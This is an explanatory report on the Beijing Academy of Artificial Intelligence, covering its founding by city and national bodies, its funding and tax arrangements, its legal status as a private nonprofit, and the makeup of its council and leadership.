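# Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence: funding, nonprofit status and governance

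## What is BAAI, and why did Beijing set it up?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), in Chinese the Zhiyuan Institute (北京智源人工智能研究院), is a nonprofit research institute that opened in Beijing in November 2018 with government backing. It builds AI models and also pays scientists elsewhere, mostly at universities, to pursue their own research. Many outsiders know it best for its annual conference, which has drawn a dozen winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, since 2019, according to Liu Sitong (2026) in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*. In June 2025 BAAI released a family of models named WuJie, including one for brain science and one meant to serve as a robot's "brain". A year later it released four AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. One reads heart scans and grew out of work with Beijing's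 Anzhen Hospital, as Zheng Cuiying (2026) reported in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*. Another, AREX, takes on scientific research from the literature search to the writing of the paper.

Three public bodies helped create BAAI. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs research policy for the central government, and the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission runs it for the city. The third is the government of Haidian, the north-western district where Peking University, Tsinghua University and much of the city's technology industry are based.

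### Who founded it

Accounts differ on which of the three founded BAAI and which only supported it. *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, says the ministry and the city government established the institute. *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), written by an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinAI, names the Municipal Science and Technology Commission and Haidian as the founders and lists the ministry as a supporter, along with universities and companies.

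A city official's 2019 speech fits the second version better. At the launch of BAAI's fellowship programme, Zhang Guanglian, deputy head of the Municipal Commission, said the Commission had supplied money and Haidian had supplied office space and help with policies for attracting staff, according to the news site Huanqiu. Zhang said the city still meant to seek the ministry's support in order to take on work from a national AI research programme.

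The ministry was also involved. It and the city jointly announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan, which BAAI was created to carry out, and a vice minister spoke at BAAI's first conference. But local bodies housed and paid for the institute in its first months, so it is probably more accurate to call BAAI a city institute with the ministry's approval than a ministry institute in Beijing.

### From the national plan to the Zhiyuan Action Plan

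The events that led to BAAI began in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan set national goals for more than a decade ahead and encouraged localities to build "AI industry clusters". It left most of the implementation to others. DigiChina describes this as the usual pattern, in which the State Council sets a direction and ministries and local governments then work out the concrete steps.

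At a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, in October 2018, Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted zones and called for breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). BAAI opened the following month. Huanqiu's account of the 2019 launch repeats this language almost word for word, including the "uncharted zone" and breakthroughs in "theory, methods, tools, systems". The shared wording shows how BAAI's backers wanted the leadership to see the institute, but it is weak evidence that the session caused the founding, since a city can hardly design and staff an institute in a few weeks.

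The ministry and the city announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan in that same month, November 2018. Xu Qiang, then head of the Municipal Commission, gave it four tasks, which DigiChina lists:

1. Create an AI "ecosystem" with an open-source platform for the city, built on public data, programming frameworks and computing infrastructure.
2. Build a high-level joint laboratory to take on basic questions of ethics, run collaborative research and promote home-grown innovation.
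3. Find, bring together and train elite AI researchers.
4. Make Beijing a global hub, through cooperation between companies and academia and through international AI summits.

No major public document came with the plan. Outsiders know about it from speeches and from the projects that followed: BAAI itself, the Zhiyuan Scholars fellowships, a joint laboratory with the computer-vision company Megvii, and a national pilot zone for AI. DigiChina pointed out that without stated goals, it is hard to tell whether the plan has worked. The national plan, by contrast, had dates and targets for the size of the industry.

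Still, the four tasks match gaps that DigiChina saw in Chinese AI at the time. China had trouble gathering and keeping the best researchers, had no widely used machine learning framework of its own, and lacked a strong debate on ethics and standards. BAAI acted on the last of these almost at once, when its ethics and safety centre published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019.

### Why a "new-type research institution"

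BAAI is what Chinese officials call a new-type research institution (新型研发机构), a policy category for bodies with independent legal status and looser rules on staff and money than ordinary state institutes. Beijing had ten of them in May 2026, Qianlong.com reported in *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). The oldest is the National Institute of Biological Sciences, which the city has used to test reforms to how it runs science. Researchers at these institutions get stable long-term support and more say over their direction and spending. Evaluators judge them at milestones set over a long cycle.

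An institute in this category does not necessarily get all of these general terms in full. For BAAI, the most direct evidence is again the 2019 launch. Huang Tiejun, its president at the time, said the aim was to find the best people and give them money they could spend freely. Under the fellowship programme, scientists were to decide the technical route and control staff, funds and equipment. BAAI would also try "lump-sum" funding (包干制), in which a researcher receives a total and does not have to justify each budget line in advance.

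The Beijing Municipal Government never published a comparison between setting up BAAI and funding a university laboratory or an existing state institute. Its later plans suggest that it chose a new institution because reforming old ones is slow, while a new one could have research autonomy and lump-sum funding from the start. In its five-year plan for 2021–2025, the government still aimed to fully implement research autonomy at universities and established institutes, and lump-sum funding was still a pilot. In its plan for 2026–2030, it again promised to extend lump-sum funding to more places.

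BAAI also gave rival universities and companies a neutral place to work together. Peking University and Tsinghua compete with each other, as do the companies that joined BAAI at its founding, and a laboratory inside any one of them would have belonged to its host. DigiChina called BAAI an experimental hub for cooperation between academia and business, backed by government money and data.

Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, questioned in 2019 what BAAI added. He asked why Megvii or the retailer JD.com wouldn't simply go to Tsinghua if they wanted an academic partner. His example was Objects365, a large set of labelled images for training object-recognition systems. BAAI's president had presented it as the institute's own release, but the paper behind it was Megvii's and listed BAAI as one of three funders. Ding wrote that BAAI might have added money or some power to coordinate, but his more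 cynical guess was that it added publicity for the benefit of bureaucrats. He exempted its work on ethics and safety from this criticism. His complaint was fair on the evidence of 2019. It is weaker now that BAAI releases its own models and agents, although a university might have been able to build them too.

Beijing had already used this type of institution in other fields. Huanqiu describes BAAI as the next important one after the Chinese Institute for Brain Research (北京脑科学与类脑研究中心) and the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences (北京量子信息科学研究院). Officials had picked several fields where they wanted basic research and were giving each its own institute. By 2021 the city's list of fields for such institutes also included blockchain, applied mathematics and stem cells.

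### BAAI in Beijing's AI policy, 2019–2026

Only a few tasks assigned to BAAI by name can be traced in the city's AI plans, and those are early, although officials often appear at its events.

The Haidian District People's Government's *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), issued on 17 May, commits the district in Article 6 to launching a 2-billion-yuan fund for AI scientists who start companies, "together with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence". This venture finance role is the only specific job the district gave BAAI by name in the measures, which is surprising for an institute for basic research. Article 1 supports research at new-type institutions in general, without naming BAAI.

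Beijing's five-year plan for 2021–2025 mentions BAAI in its chapter on Zhongguancun Science City, the innovation area in Haidian. The chapter commits the city, more than BAAI itself, to speeding up the building of BAAI and an edge-computing institute as part of a varied community for basic research.

In 2023 the city turned to large models. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, a consultation draft of a three-year AI plan, lists the Zhiyuan Scholars among the talent programmes to continue. It also directs new-type institutions to do "goal-oriented" organised research on general-purpose agents and scientific computing, which is slightly at odds with the free choice of topic that Huang Tiejun had offered in 2019. The English version of the final text, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development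 of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), keeps the research directions but does not name BAAI.

The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) published 21 measures on artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the plan, and their English version does not mention BAAI either. AGI means AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the Jamestown Foundation considers these measures the first systematic policy below the national level to treat it as an achievable goal. The city promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, assemble Chinese-language training data and set up open platforms for testing large models. An institute like BAAI could do much of this work, but the English text does not specify who should.

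After that, the emphasis shifts towards industry. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), written jointly with other city departments, promotes the use of AI in fields such as robotics, education and healthcare. Wang Nan (2026), a reporter for *China City News*, gives its targets for the end of 2025 as three to five advanced foundation models, 100 good industry-specific models and 1,000 successful applications. A 2025 draft for Haidian's science city, the Beijing Municipal Government's *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, shows the same shift at district level. The 2019 measures opened with top scientists and their teams, while the draft's first articles offer project grants for disruptive technology and computing subsidies for model companies. In January 2026, the city set a goal of building a core AI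 industry worth more than a trillion yuan within two years through nine initiatives, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026).

Beijing has continued to make policy for research. Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) describes a 2025–2027 plan for AI in science, the first local policy in China devoted to the subject. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) explains a further plan with 18 tasks, including laboratories that run experiments autonomously. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports July 2026 measures to speed up the development of AI agents. BAAI had released its research agent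 and three others the month before. The institute and the city clearly have similar priorities, but that is not evidence that one directed the other.

Open source was the first of Xu Qiang's four tasks in 2018. In December 2025 the city issued an open-source plan for 2026–2028 that calls for new-type research institutions in this field, as Yang Na reported in *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用*. Officials evidently thought the work still needed more institutional support. It is unclear whether they meant new bodies or a larger role for existing ones.

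BAAI is also absent from the innovation chapters and the main AI passage of Beijing's five-year plan for 2026–2030. In those chapters, the city promises to raise the international influence of new-type institutions and to create more of them in energy, communications and materials. When Mayor Yin Yong opened BAAI's conference in June 2025, he spoke about talent, open-source data and industrial use. According to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025), he presented all of these as aims for Beijing and assigned none of them to BAAI.

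### The city's other AI institutes

In 2020, less than two years after BAAI was founded, Beijing's government, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education backed a second body, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Its founder and director is Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision scientist who returned to China that September from the University of California, Los Angeles. The two institutes' names are easy to confuse, but their roles differ considerably.

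BIGAI exists to pursue AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that it has deliberately avoided very large language models. Its scientists instead work on systems that learn from few examples, an approach they call "small data, big task", using ideas from neuroscience and cognitive science. Zhu has compared the project's importance to that of China's nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University created a state key laboratory headed by Zhu, according to *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), a brochure published by the World Robot Conference.

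BAAI has no single theory of this kind. Its first research areas ranged from the mathematics of AI to chips and information retrieval, and Zhiyuan Scholars could choose any project not on an unpublished list of excluded topics. The city was in effect funding one scientist's programme at BIGAI and many people's ideas at BAAI. A government that does not know which approach will lead to advanced AI has some reason to fund both.

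The third institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), overlaps more with BAAI. It is also a new-type research institution, but it works under the Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, according to a profile from Beijing Normal University. It develops safety and governance frameworks, studies long-term risks from AI, and tries to connect research with company self-regulation and government oversight. BAAI has had its own centre for ethics and safety since 2019, first under the researcher Zeng Yi, but it also builds more capable models, while Beijing-AISI works only on safety.

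The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's national counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in late 2023. It is a network of existing institutions with no large laboratory of its own. Before CnAISDA was set up, the think tank IAPS searched for Chinese bodies that did similar work. Its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* listed BAAI among the five most promising and recommended it for international cooperation, but not for technical testing or standards. BAAI had held safety forums at two successive conferences, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell. It was also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about extreme risks.

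It is less certain whether BAAI belongs to CnAISDA. IAPS wrote in an August 2025 note that its paper had already described most of the network's members. BAAI is one of the institutions in that paper, so membership is plausible, but the note does not name the members. Any formal role for BAAI in the network is also unconfirmed.

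## Who pays for BAAI, and how much?

Beijing's city government put 340 million yuan (about $53 million) into BAAI in 2018 and 2019, according to VentureBeat. This is the best public figure for the institute's income. BAAI opened in November 2018, so the money covers about 14 months of work and probably some start-up costs. It is unclear whether the total includes money from Haidian District, which has its own budget.

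The origin of the figure is also unclear. VentureBeat published it in 2021 and mentioned a 2019 speech in which an unnamed Beijing official pledged continued support. The official may have been Yin Yong, then a vice-mayor, who spoke at BAAI's first conference on 31 October 2019. In Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), Yin describes BAAI as a new-type research institution that the city strongly supports, but gives no sum or number of years. If this was the speech, the 340 million yuan figure came from somewhere else.

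BAAI probably passed some of the money on to scientists elsewhere. It had picked 69 Zhiyuan Scholars by the end of October 2019. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) gives a rate of over 500,000 yuan a year for each scholar. At that rate, the 69 would have cost over 34.5 million yuan a year.

The early figure is a poor guide to later funding. In 2019 BAAI mostly funded fellowships, released datasets and set up joint laboratories. By June 2021 it had led the development of WuDao 2.0, a text and image model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the values a model learns in training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Such work needs far more computing power, though the city's grant may not have paid for it. A later total is most likely to appear in municipal budgets, audit and procurement notices, or BAAI's annual reports.

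LabIndex's *BAAI*, a profile on an index site, puts the annual budget at 3–5 billion yuan without citing a source. Even the low end is almost nine times what the city paid over 2018 and 2019 together. BAAI could have grown that much after moving into large models, but the estimate can't be treated as fact without a source. LabIndex also says BAAI has access to an $8.2 billion national AI investment fund, but the fund's size doesn't show how much research income, if any, BAAI gets from it.

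### Other possible sources of money

Haidian District's known support for BAAI is mostly in kind, such as office space. Peking University, where BAAI's first president was a professor, described the institute as under the "direction and support" of both the city and the district. None of this shows that Haidian gave BAAI a cash grant.

The district's 2019 fund for scientists who start companies is not BAAI income, even though BAAI was to help launch it. Such funds may also raise less than they announce. By the end of 2018, Chinese government investment funds had raised less than a third of their announced totals, according to the Chinese edition of a CSET brief on AI spending.

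Haidian's 2025 draft measures would provide up to 300 million yuan a year for projects on disruptive technology, with a limit of 30 million per project. They would provide up to another 300 million a year for computing subsidies. A company that trains large models on Chinese computing power could recover up to half of its computing costs, with a limit of 20 million yuan a year. BAAI may not qualify for the computing subsidies because they are for companies. It could be a better candidate for the project grants, but there is no evidence that it has received one.

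Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, told BAAI's conference in October 2019 that the ministry would support the city of Beijing's work on basic theory, shared technologies, service platforms and attracting talent. In Huanqiu's account, Li did not mention a grant to BAAI.

A project funded by the central government would have helped BAAI but not replaced the city's money. According to CSET, the ministry's main AI programme offered 870 million yuan for up to 39 projects in October 2018, an average of about 22 million yuan each if it funded all 39. Zhiyuan Scholars may also hold national grants through their universities, but those grants would be the universities' income, not BAAI's.

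BAAI trained WuDao 2.0 on 4.9 terabytes of text and images. VentureBeat reports that it used supercomputers and clusters of ordinary GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. VentureBeat does not say who owned the machines or what BAAI paid for them. If a public computing centre or a partner lent them cheaply, BAAI's cash income would greatly understate its resources. The government data that DigiChina mentioned would be another contribution in kind, but there is no list of what it included or what it was worth.

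**Companies.** BAAI has had many company partners, but the accounts of these partnerships give no sums. It had joint laboratories with Megvii and JD.com by October 2019. Feng, in *US-China tech war* (2021), counted 22 partners for WuDao 2.0, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the video company Kuaishou. A partner might have given money, lent engineers, shared data or just tried out the model. In one documented case, BAAI helped fund a partner's work, Megvii's Objects365 dataset.

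**Services, patents and shareholdings.** Institutes of BAAI's kind can earn income besides government funding and let researchers profit from their inventions, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019). The Beijing Municipal Government credited BAAI with 44 patents in its first three years, which it could license. BAAI also has links to start-ups, and shares in them could one day pay a return. Its actual licence fees, service income and dividends are unknown.

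BAAI also belongs to an alliance of AI laboratories and investors that started in Guangzhou with nearly 3 billion yuan of funds signed, Newsgd reported. That money is for investment in AI, and BAAI does not receive any of it simply by being a member.

### How Beijing controls the money

Huang Tiejun told the 2019 conference that the institute was following trial measures the city had issued in 2018 for "world-class" new-type research institutions. Two weeks before the conference, the Beijing Municipal People's Government issued *Policies and Measures for Deepening the Reform* (2019), which set out how the city wanted to loosen control over research money. The 2019 rules cover city-funded research in general, and BAAI's own terms may differ.

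The city promised more steady funding for basic research and fewer restrictions on individual projects. An ordinary project has an agreed budget with separate lines for equipment, travel, staff and other costs. Under the 2019 measures, the research institution can move money between most lines without asking permission, as long as the total stays the same. It can also approve extra equipment itself and file a record when the project ends. Indirect costs, which cover overheads and performance pay, should not rise.

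The measures also raised the limit on indirect costs for some projects that need little laboratory equipment. The limit is now 30% of direct costs after subtracting equipment, or 60% for basic research in mathematics and physics. A project with 8 million yuan of direct costs, including 2 million for equipment, could add 1.8 million yuan of indirect costs at 30% or 3.6 million at 60%. Any share of the indirect costs can go to performance pay, which helps theoretical work, where people are the main expense.

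Lump-sum funding goes further by dropping the fixed budget lines. The city planned to try it in basic research at selected universities, institutes and hospitals with strong results and a good record. Recipients could spend the money on anything not on a "negative list" of forbidden uses. BAAI had announced its own trial six months before these measures, so it was probably one of the first places in Beijing to try it.

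In return for this freedom, the city checks results at milestones. It generally does not inspect projects shorter than three years before they end. A scientist who worked diligently but chose a technical route that failed is not blamed for missing the target. Auditors can rely on an institution's internal audits and leave out problems the institution has already found and fixed. Beijing's new-type institutions still worked this way in 2026, according to *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model*.

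National policy also gives BAAI reason to expect continued funding. The ministry's 2019 opinions require the supervisory unit or the funder of a new-type institution to provide guarantees for its management, operation and research. This is a firmer commitment than a statement in a speech, but it doesn't set a budget. Under the same passage, "the entity that establishes the institution can dissolve it" (CSET's translation).

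Worries about the long term remain despite the guarantees. *新型研发机构建设的经验与启示*, a study of eight of Beijing's new-type institutions by the science ministry's evaluation centre, found that they had done well at gathering resources and reforming how they work, but were weaker at sustaining themselves. The finding is about the group, so it doesn't show whether BAAI has this problem.

### Tax relief for companies that fund basic research

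To share the cost, Beijing said in its 2019 measures that it would use tax policy to encourage companies to fund basic research, including by helping to build new-type institutions. National tax relief followed in 2022. In October 2025 the Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the city's tax bureau published *北京市企业出资基础研究合同登记操作指引*, which explains how to claim the relief.

A company that pays a nonprofit research institute, a university or a government science fund for basic research can deduct twice the amount of the payment from its taxable profit. An institute or university that receives the money owes no income tax on it.

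Suppose a company gives 10 million yuan to a nonprofit institute and pays tax on its profits at 25%:

| Million yuan | Ordinary full deduction | With the extra 100% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gift | 10 | 10 |
| Deduction from taxable profit | 10 | 20 |
| Tax saved at 25% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cost to the company after tax | 7.5 | 5 |

The institute gets 10 million yuan, with the company bearing half the cost and the state the other half in lost tax. To get the full benefit that year, the company needs at least 20 million yuan of taxable profit before these deductions. A company taxed at 15%, the rate for certified high-tech firms, would save only 3 million yuan in tax, so the gift would cost it 7 million.

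The company and the recipient must sign a contract that states the amount, the type of basic research, the problem they hope to solve and the form of the results, so "gift" is a slightly loose word for this. At least one of them must be registered in Beijing. The company applies to the Commission if it is a Beijing company; otherwise the recipient applies. After an initial check and an expert review, the Commission sends the approved names and amounts to the tax bureau. Both sides must keep their records, and the recipient must make sure that the money goes to basic research. A false contract can put them on a register of research misconduct. The procedure covers agreements signed since the start of 2025.

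The guidance does not mention BAAI, but as a nonprofit research institute it looks like it could benefit, provided it meets the definition in the national rules. Not every payment from a partner would count. If Xiaomi paid BAAI to improve a phone assistant, for example, that would be product development and the extra deduction would not apply. There is no evidence yet that any company has used the relief for a payment to BAAI.

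### BAAI's share of China's public AI spending

The 340 million yuan was a lot for a new institute but little compared with China's total public spending on AI research. In a CSET brief, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated with low to moderate confidence that this total was "a few billion dollars" in 2018. They were more confident that it was not the tens of billions some American commentators had suggested.

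China publishes no budget line for AI, so they estimated the spending indirectly. They started from the finance ministry's figures for research spending, which include local as well as central government. They then estimated what share of projects in two large national programmes concerned AI, and applied those shares to civilian research as a whole. For the military, they had to guess from spending that the ministry left unexplained. Their estimate ranged from about $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, and they asked readers to rely only on its rough order of magnitude.

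Spread evenly over 2018 and 2019, Beijing's money for BAAI comes to 170 million yuan a year, or about $25 million at the exchange rate CSET used. That is between 0.3% and 1.3% of the estimated national total. The comparison is rough, since BAAI barely existed in 2018 and probably got most of the money in 2019. Acharya and Arnold concluded that most public money went to applied work and development, so BAAI's share of public spending on basic AI research alone would have been larger.

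Even this estimate may be too ambitious, since STPI, a US science policy institute, concluded that nobody could credibly estimate China's wider non-military spending on AI research from the available data. STPI counted $138 million for AI in the national programmes it could examine, while CSET's approach gave $211 million to $452 million. The $25 million a year from one city for one institute looks considerably more important when compared with STPI's lower count.

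## In what sense is BAAI a nonprofit, and who directs it?

BAAI probably has the legal form of a private non-enterprise unit (民办非企业单位), which Chinese law provides for nonprofit service bodies set up with non-state assets. The best evidence is a policy article on how to run research institutes. *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系* (Xu Qiang, Ding Shuai and Liu Zhengkun, 2025) names BAAI as an institute working within the framework for such units. Xu gives an email address at the Municipal Science and Technology Commission, so he is almost certainly the Xu Qiang who headed the Commission when it announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan, and he should know the legal form of an institute the city helped create.

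BAAI's entry in the official register of social organisations is unconfirmed, as are the terms of its charter, which would set out its purpose and its council's powers. The following description of the legal form therefore applies to BAAI only if the article by Xu and colleagues is right.

### What the form requires

The private non-enterprise unit (民办非企业单位) is a very broad legal form. The Beijing Civil Affairs Bureau's list of units chosen for spot audits in 2025, *2025年度民办非企业单位抽查审计名单*, includes private colleges, services for the elderly, a skating club and a centre that promotes tai chi. In 2016 the government was renaming the form "social service organisation" and drafting new regulations, according to *社会组织登记服务涉税课题* (2016), a research plan by a civil affairs ministry centre and the China Taxation Society. Ten years later, officials still use the old name and the 1998 regulations.

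Under those regulations, companies, associations or private citizens can set up such a unit with non-state assets to provide nonprofit services. They must first get consent from the government body responsible for their field, called the supervisory unit, and then register with the civil affairs department. BAAI's supervisory unit is probably the Municipal Science and Technology Commission, but this is also unconfirmed.

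Each year the unit must report on its work to the civil affairs department. The Guizhou Department of Civil Affairs's *贵州省社会组织年度检查工作指南* (2026) is a provincial guide, but it sets out the national rule. The report must cover:

- compliance with the law and state policy
- registration procedures
- activities under the charter
- changes in staff and organisation
- financial management

A unit that refuses inspection can get a warning, an order to correct the problem or a temporary ban on its activities. In serious cases it loses its registration. BAAI would therefore have to report its finances to officials every year, although the public knows little about them.

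A nonprofit of this kind can charge for services and end the year with a surplus, but nobody can take that surplus as profit. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2019 opinions on new-type research institutions encourage this legal form. They direct any profit mainly towards the institute's operations, development and research, and forbid dividends to its funders.

The finance ministry and tax administration's *关于非营利组织免税资格认定管理有关问题的通知* (2018) requires a tax-exempt nonprofit to spend all its income on its nonprofit purpose, apart from reasonable costs. It may pay reasonable wages but may not distribute its property, openly or in disguise. Average pay can't exceed twice the average at similar organisations in the area. Because the limit is on the average, an institute could still pay a few leading researchers far more.

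If a tax-exempt body closes, its remaining assets must go to public-benefit or nonprofit purposes. Otherwise the registration authority can arrange to transfer them to an organisation with the same character and aims. Contributors keep no property rights in what they give, so a company that had donated computers could not ask for them back.

However, the notice excludes governments and their departments from its definition of "contributors", so this condition does not require Beijing to give up its rights in property it supplied. Whether the city kept any such rights in BAAI's equipment or models would depend on its agreements with BAAI, which are not public.

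It is also unclear whether BAAI has the tax exemption. The Beijing Academy of Blockchain and Edge Computing, a sister institute that Xu and colleagues place in the same legal framework, appears in the Beijing Municipal Finance Bureau's *北京市2021年度取得非营利组织免税资格的单位名单（第六批）* (2022). BAAI does not, but the list covers only the sixth batch for that year, so BAAI could be in another. The list suggests that a city-backed institute can qualify, but it is weaker evidence that BAAI did not.

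### Why a state-funded institute can be "private"

An institute can be called "private" even when a city government pays for it. The Chinese word, 民办, literally means "run by the people", and the legal test concerns who sets a body up and with what assets. The government can still give the body grants later.

The civil affairs ministry's 1999 registration rules require at least two-thirds of a unit's property to be non-state when its founders apply. With 3 million yuan of founding property, for example, at least 2 million would have to come from non-state sources. A fairly small sum from a company or association could therefore meet the requirement, and the city could give much larger grants after registration. BAAI could have satisfied the rule this way, but who provided its founding property is unknown.

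In an ordinary state institute, a government staffing office has to approve the number of posts, as Xu and colleagues explain. New-type institutions appeal to the city because they can avoid this control. Some are "three-no" public institutions, with no fixed posts, no administrative rank and no staffing budget. Others are companies or private non-enterprise units. Beijing's brain research institute is a "three-no" institution, while BAAI is apparently private.

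BAAI's current leaders use "nonprofit" in a broader sense than the legal one. In an interview with Luo Yidan (2026, *AI浪潮录｜王仲远*), BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, said the institute does what universities can't do and companies don't want to do. When a project is ready for the market, BAAI hands it over to a company. Wang compared the early BAAI to OpenAI, which was also a nonprofit, but said OpenAI had since become a commercial company while BAAI had not. He also said that a nonprofit should consider whether AI helps people, and that BAAI planned to publish safety tests and standards for robots and other physical AI in December 2026.

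BAAI always had some commercial side, though. In 2021 it planned to bring its models together on one platform and might later sell access to it, according to *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion* (Du, 2021). Selling access would be compatible with nonprofit status if the income went back into the institute. Wang also told Luo that companies BAAI had incubated now bring it new research money.

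BAAI's transfers of research results to companies are harder to judge. A nonprofit can't pay dividends to its researchers, but they can leave and get rich from a company built on its research results. The nonprofit has not given its property away if the company pays a fair price in fees or shares, but a much lower price could make the transfer a disguised distribution, which the tax rules forbid. BAAI has not published the terms of its transfers, so there is no basis for saying that it broke this rule. But the lack of dividends doesn't prove that nobody profits.

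### How the council and president are meant to work

State research institutes in China usually have a president who works under the leadership of a Communist Party committee. The institute's sponsor chooses both the Party leaders and the president. Xu and colleagues write that the president of a non-state institute usually answers to a council. Wang described BAAI's early structure in nearly the same words, as having a president responsible under the leadership of a council.

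The ministry's 2019 opinions recommend this arrangement for new-type institutions with several investors. The council selects the president, adopts and amends the charter, and approves plans, budgets and pay. Its members should in principle include funders, people from industry, experts in the field and representatives of the institute. The charter should specify how the chair and other members get their seats.

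Available documents only partly show how far BAAI follows this model. It has a council and a president, but it is not clear who appoints the chair, how long members serve, or whether the council can dismiss the president on its own. Such details affect how much power the council has. It would have much less, for example, if it could choose a president only from names approved by the city than if it could run its own search.

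BAAI is a private non-enterprise unit, and according to Xu and colleagues, civil servants cannot sit on the council of such a unit. The ministry wants funders on the council, but this rule excludes the officials responsible for money from the city, BAAI's main funder. BAAI therefore has a strategic guidance committee (战略指导委员会), which considers development strategy, the allocation of major resources, the commercial use of research, and evaluation.

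This committee may be the city's main formal means of influencing BAAI's decisions. Xu and colleagues recommend that such bodies include representatives of the sponsoring department, senior scientists, managers and entrepreneurs. They also recommend that an institute's council or guidance committee handle matters including the appointment of managers. But they do not name the members of BAAI's committee or specify whether its advice binds the council. If it does, the absence of officials from the council does little to limit the city's influence.

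BAAI also has an academic committee and an evaluation committee. Xu and colleagues recommend how such bodies should divide decisions in any research institute. For a new research direction, the academic committee would make a proposal, managers would turn it into a plan and the council would decide. For a senior appointment, managers would nominate a candidate, the academic committee would review the person's work and managers would make the final choice. The evaluation committee would then judge both research and management, with foreign scientists taking part where possible and with a full review normally every five years.

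These are recommendations and may not match BAAI's own procedures. Xu and colleagues praise BAAI and the blockchain institute for giving scientists power while keeping them in check. But their evidence of success is a blockchain system that grew out of the blockchain institute, and they give no results for BAAI. Xu also has an obvious interest in the model's success because he helped introduce it.

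Xu and colleagues criticize how other institutions are governed. At some new-type institutes, council members don't represent the funders, so nobody is clearly responsible and insiders gain too much control. Other councils are full of eminent scientists and university presidents who are too busy to govern. Xu and colleagues don't accuse BAAI of either fault, but the membership of its council in 2021 is a reason to ask about both.

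### Who has led BAAI

Zhang Hongjiang was the first known chair of the council. He had helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and later ran the software company Kingsoft. Du credits him with leading the project that resulted in BAAI. Huanqiu reported that he hosted the opening of BAAI's first conference as council chair in October 2019. He still held the post in June 2021, by which time he was also a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital.

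Huang Tiejun was both president and vice-chair in 2021. The head of daily management therefore sat on the body that was supposed to supervise him, much as a chief executive often sits on a company's board. Du names four other members:

- Song-Chun Zhu (Zhu Songchun) of Peking University
- Wang Haifeng of the search company Baidu
- Sun Jian of Megvii
- Cui Baoqiu of Xiaomi

These four were not the full council, but three of them worked for companies that Du also lists as BAAI's partners. They could tell the institute what industry needed, but they also had an interest in which projects it chose and who could use the results. Zhu's position was also unusual because he was already running BIGAI, the city's other large AI institute. It is not known whether members had to step aside from decisions that affected their own employers.

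None of the six people named was a serving government official, which fits the rule Xu and colleagues describe. Officials came to BAAI's events, but speaking at a conference does not give them a vote on the council.

Sun died in 2022. Wang Zhongyuan became president in 2024, after working for more than six years at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and then as a vice-president at a large internet company. Huang has since replaced Zhang as chair. Huanqiu's *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (2026) lists Huang as chair in January 2026, and Jia Jiye's *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* (2026) does so again in June. Huang may have become chair when Wang Zhongyuan arrived, but the date is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether Zhu, Wang Haifeng and Cui remain on the council.

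Huang, BAAI's first known president, now chairs the council to which his successor, Wang, answers. Huang knows the institute well enough to ask informed questions, but he may also have to judge decisions that began under his management. Wang told Luo that as president he has had to accept limited resources and stop insisting that talented people stay.

### The academic advisers

In 2021 BAAI's academic advisory committee included Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Hopcroft, a Turing Award winner. Du describes them as advisers and does not indicate that they could vote on budgets or appointments. Their presence shows that BAAI could attract leading foreign scientists, but it is weak evidence of outside control, since a president can usually ignore an adviser more easily than a council member.

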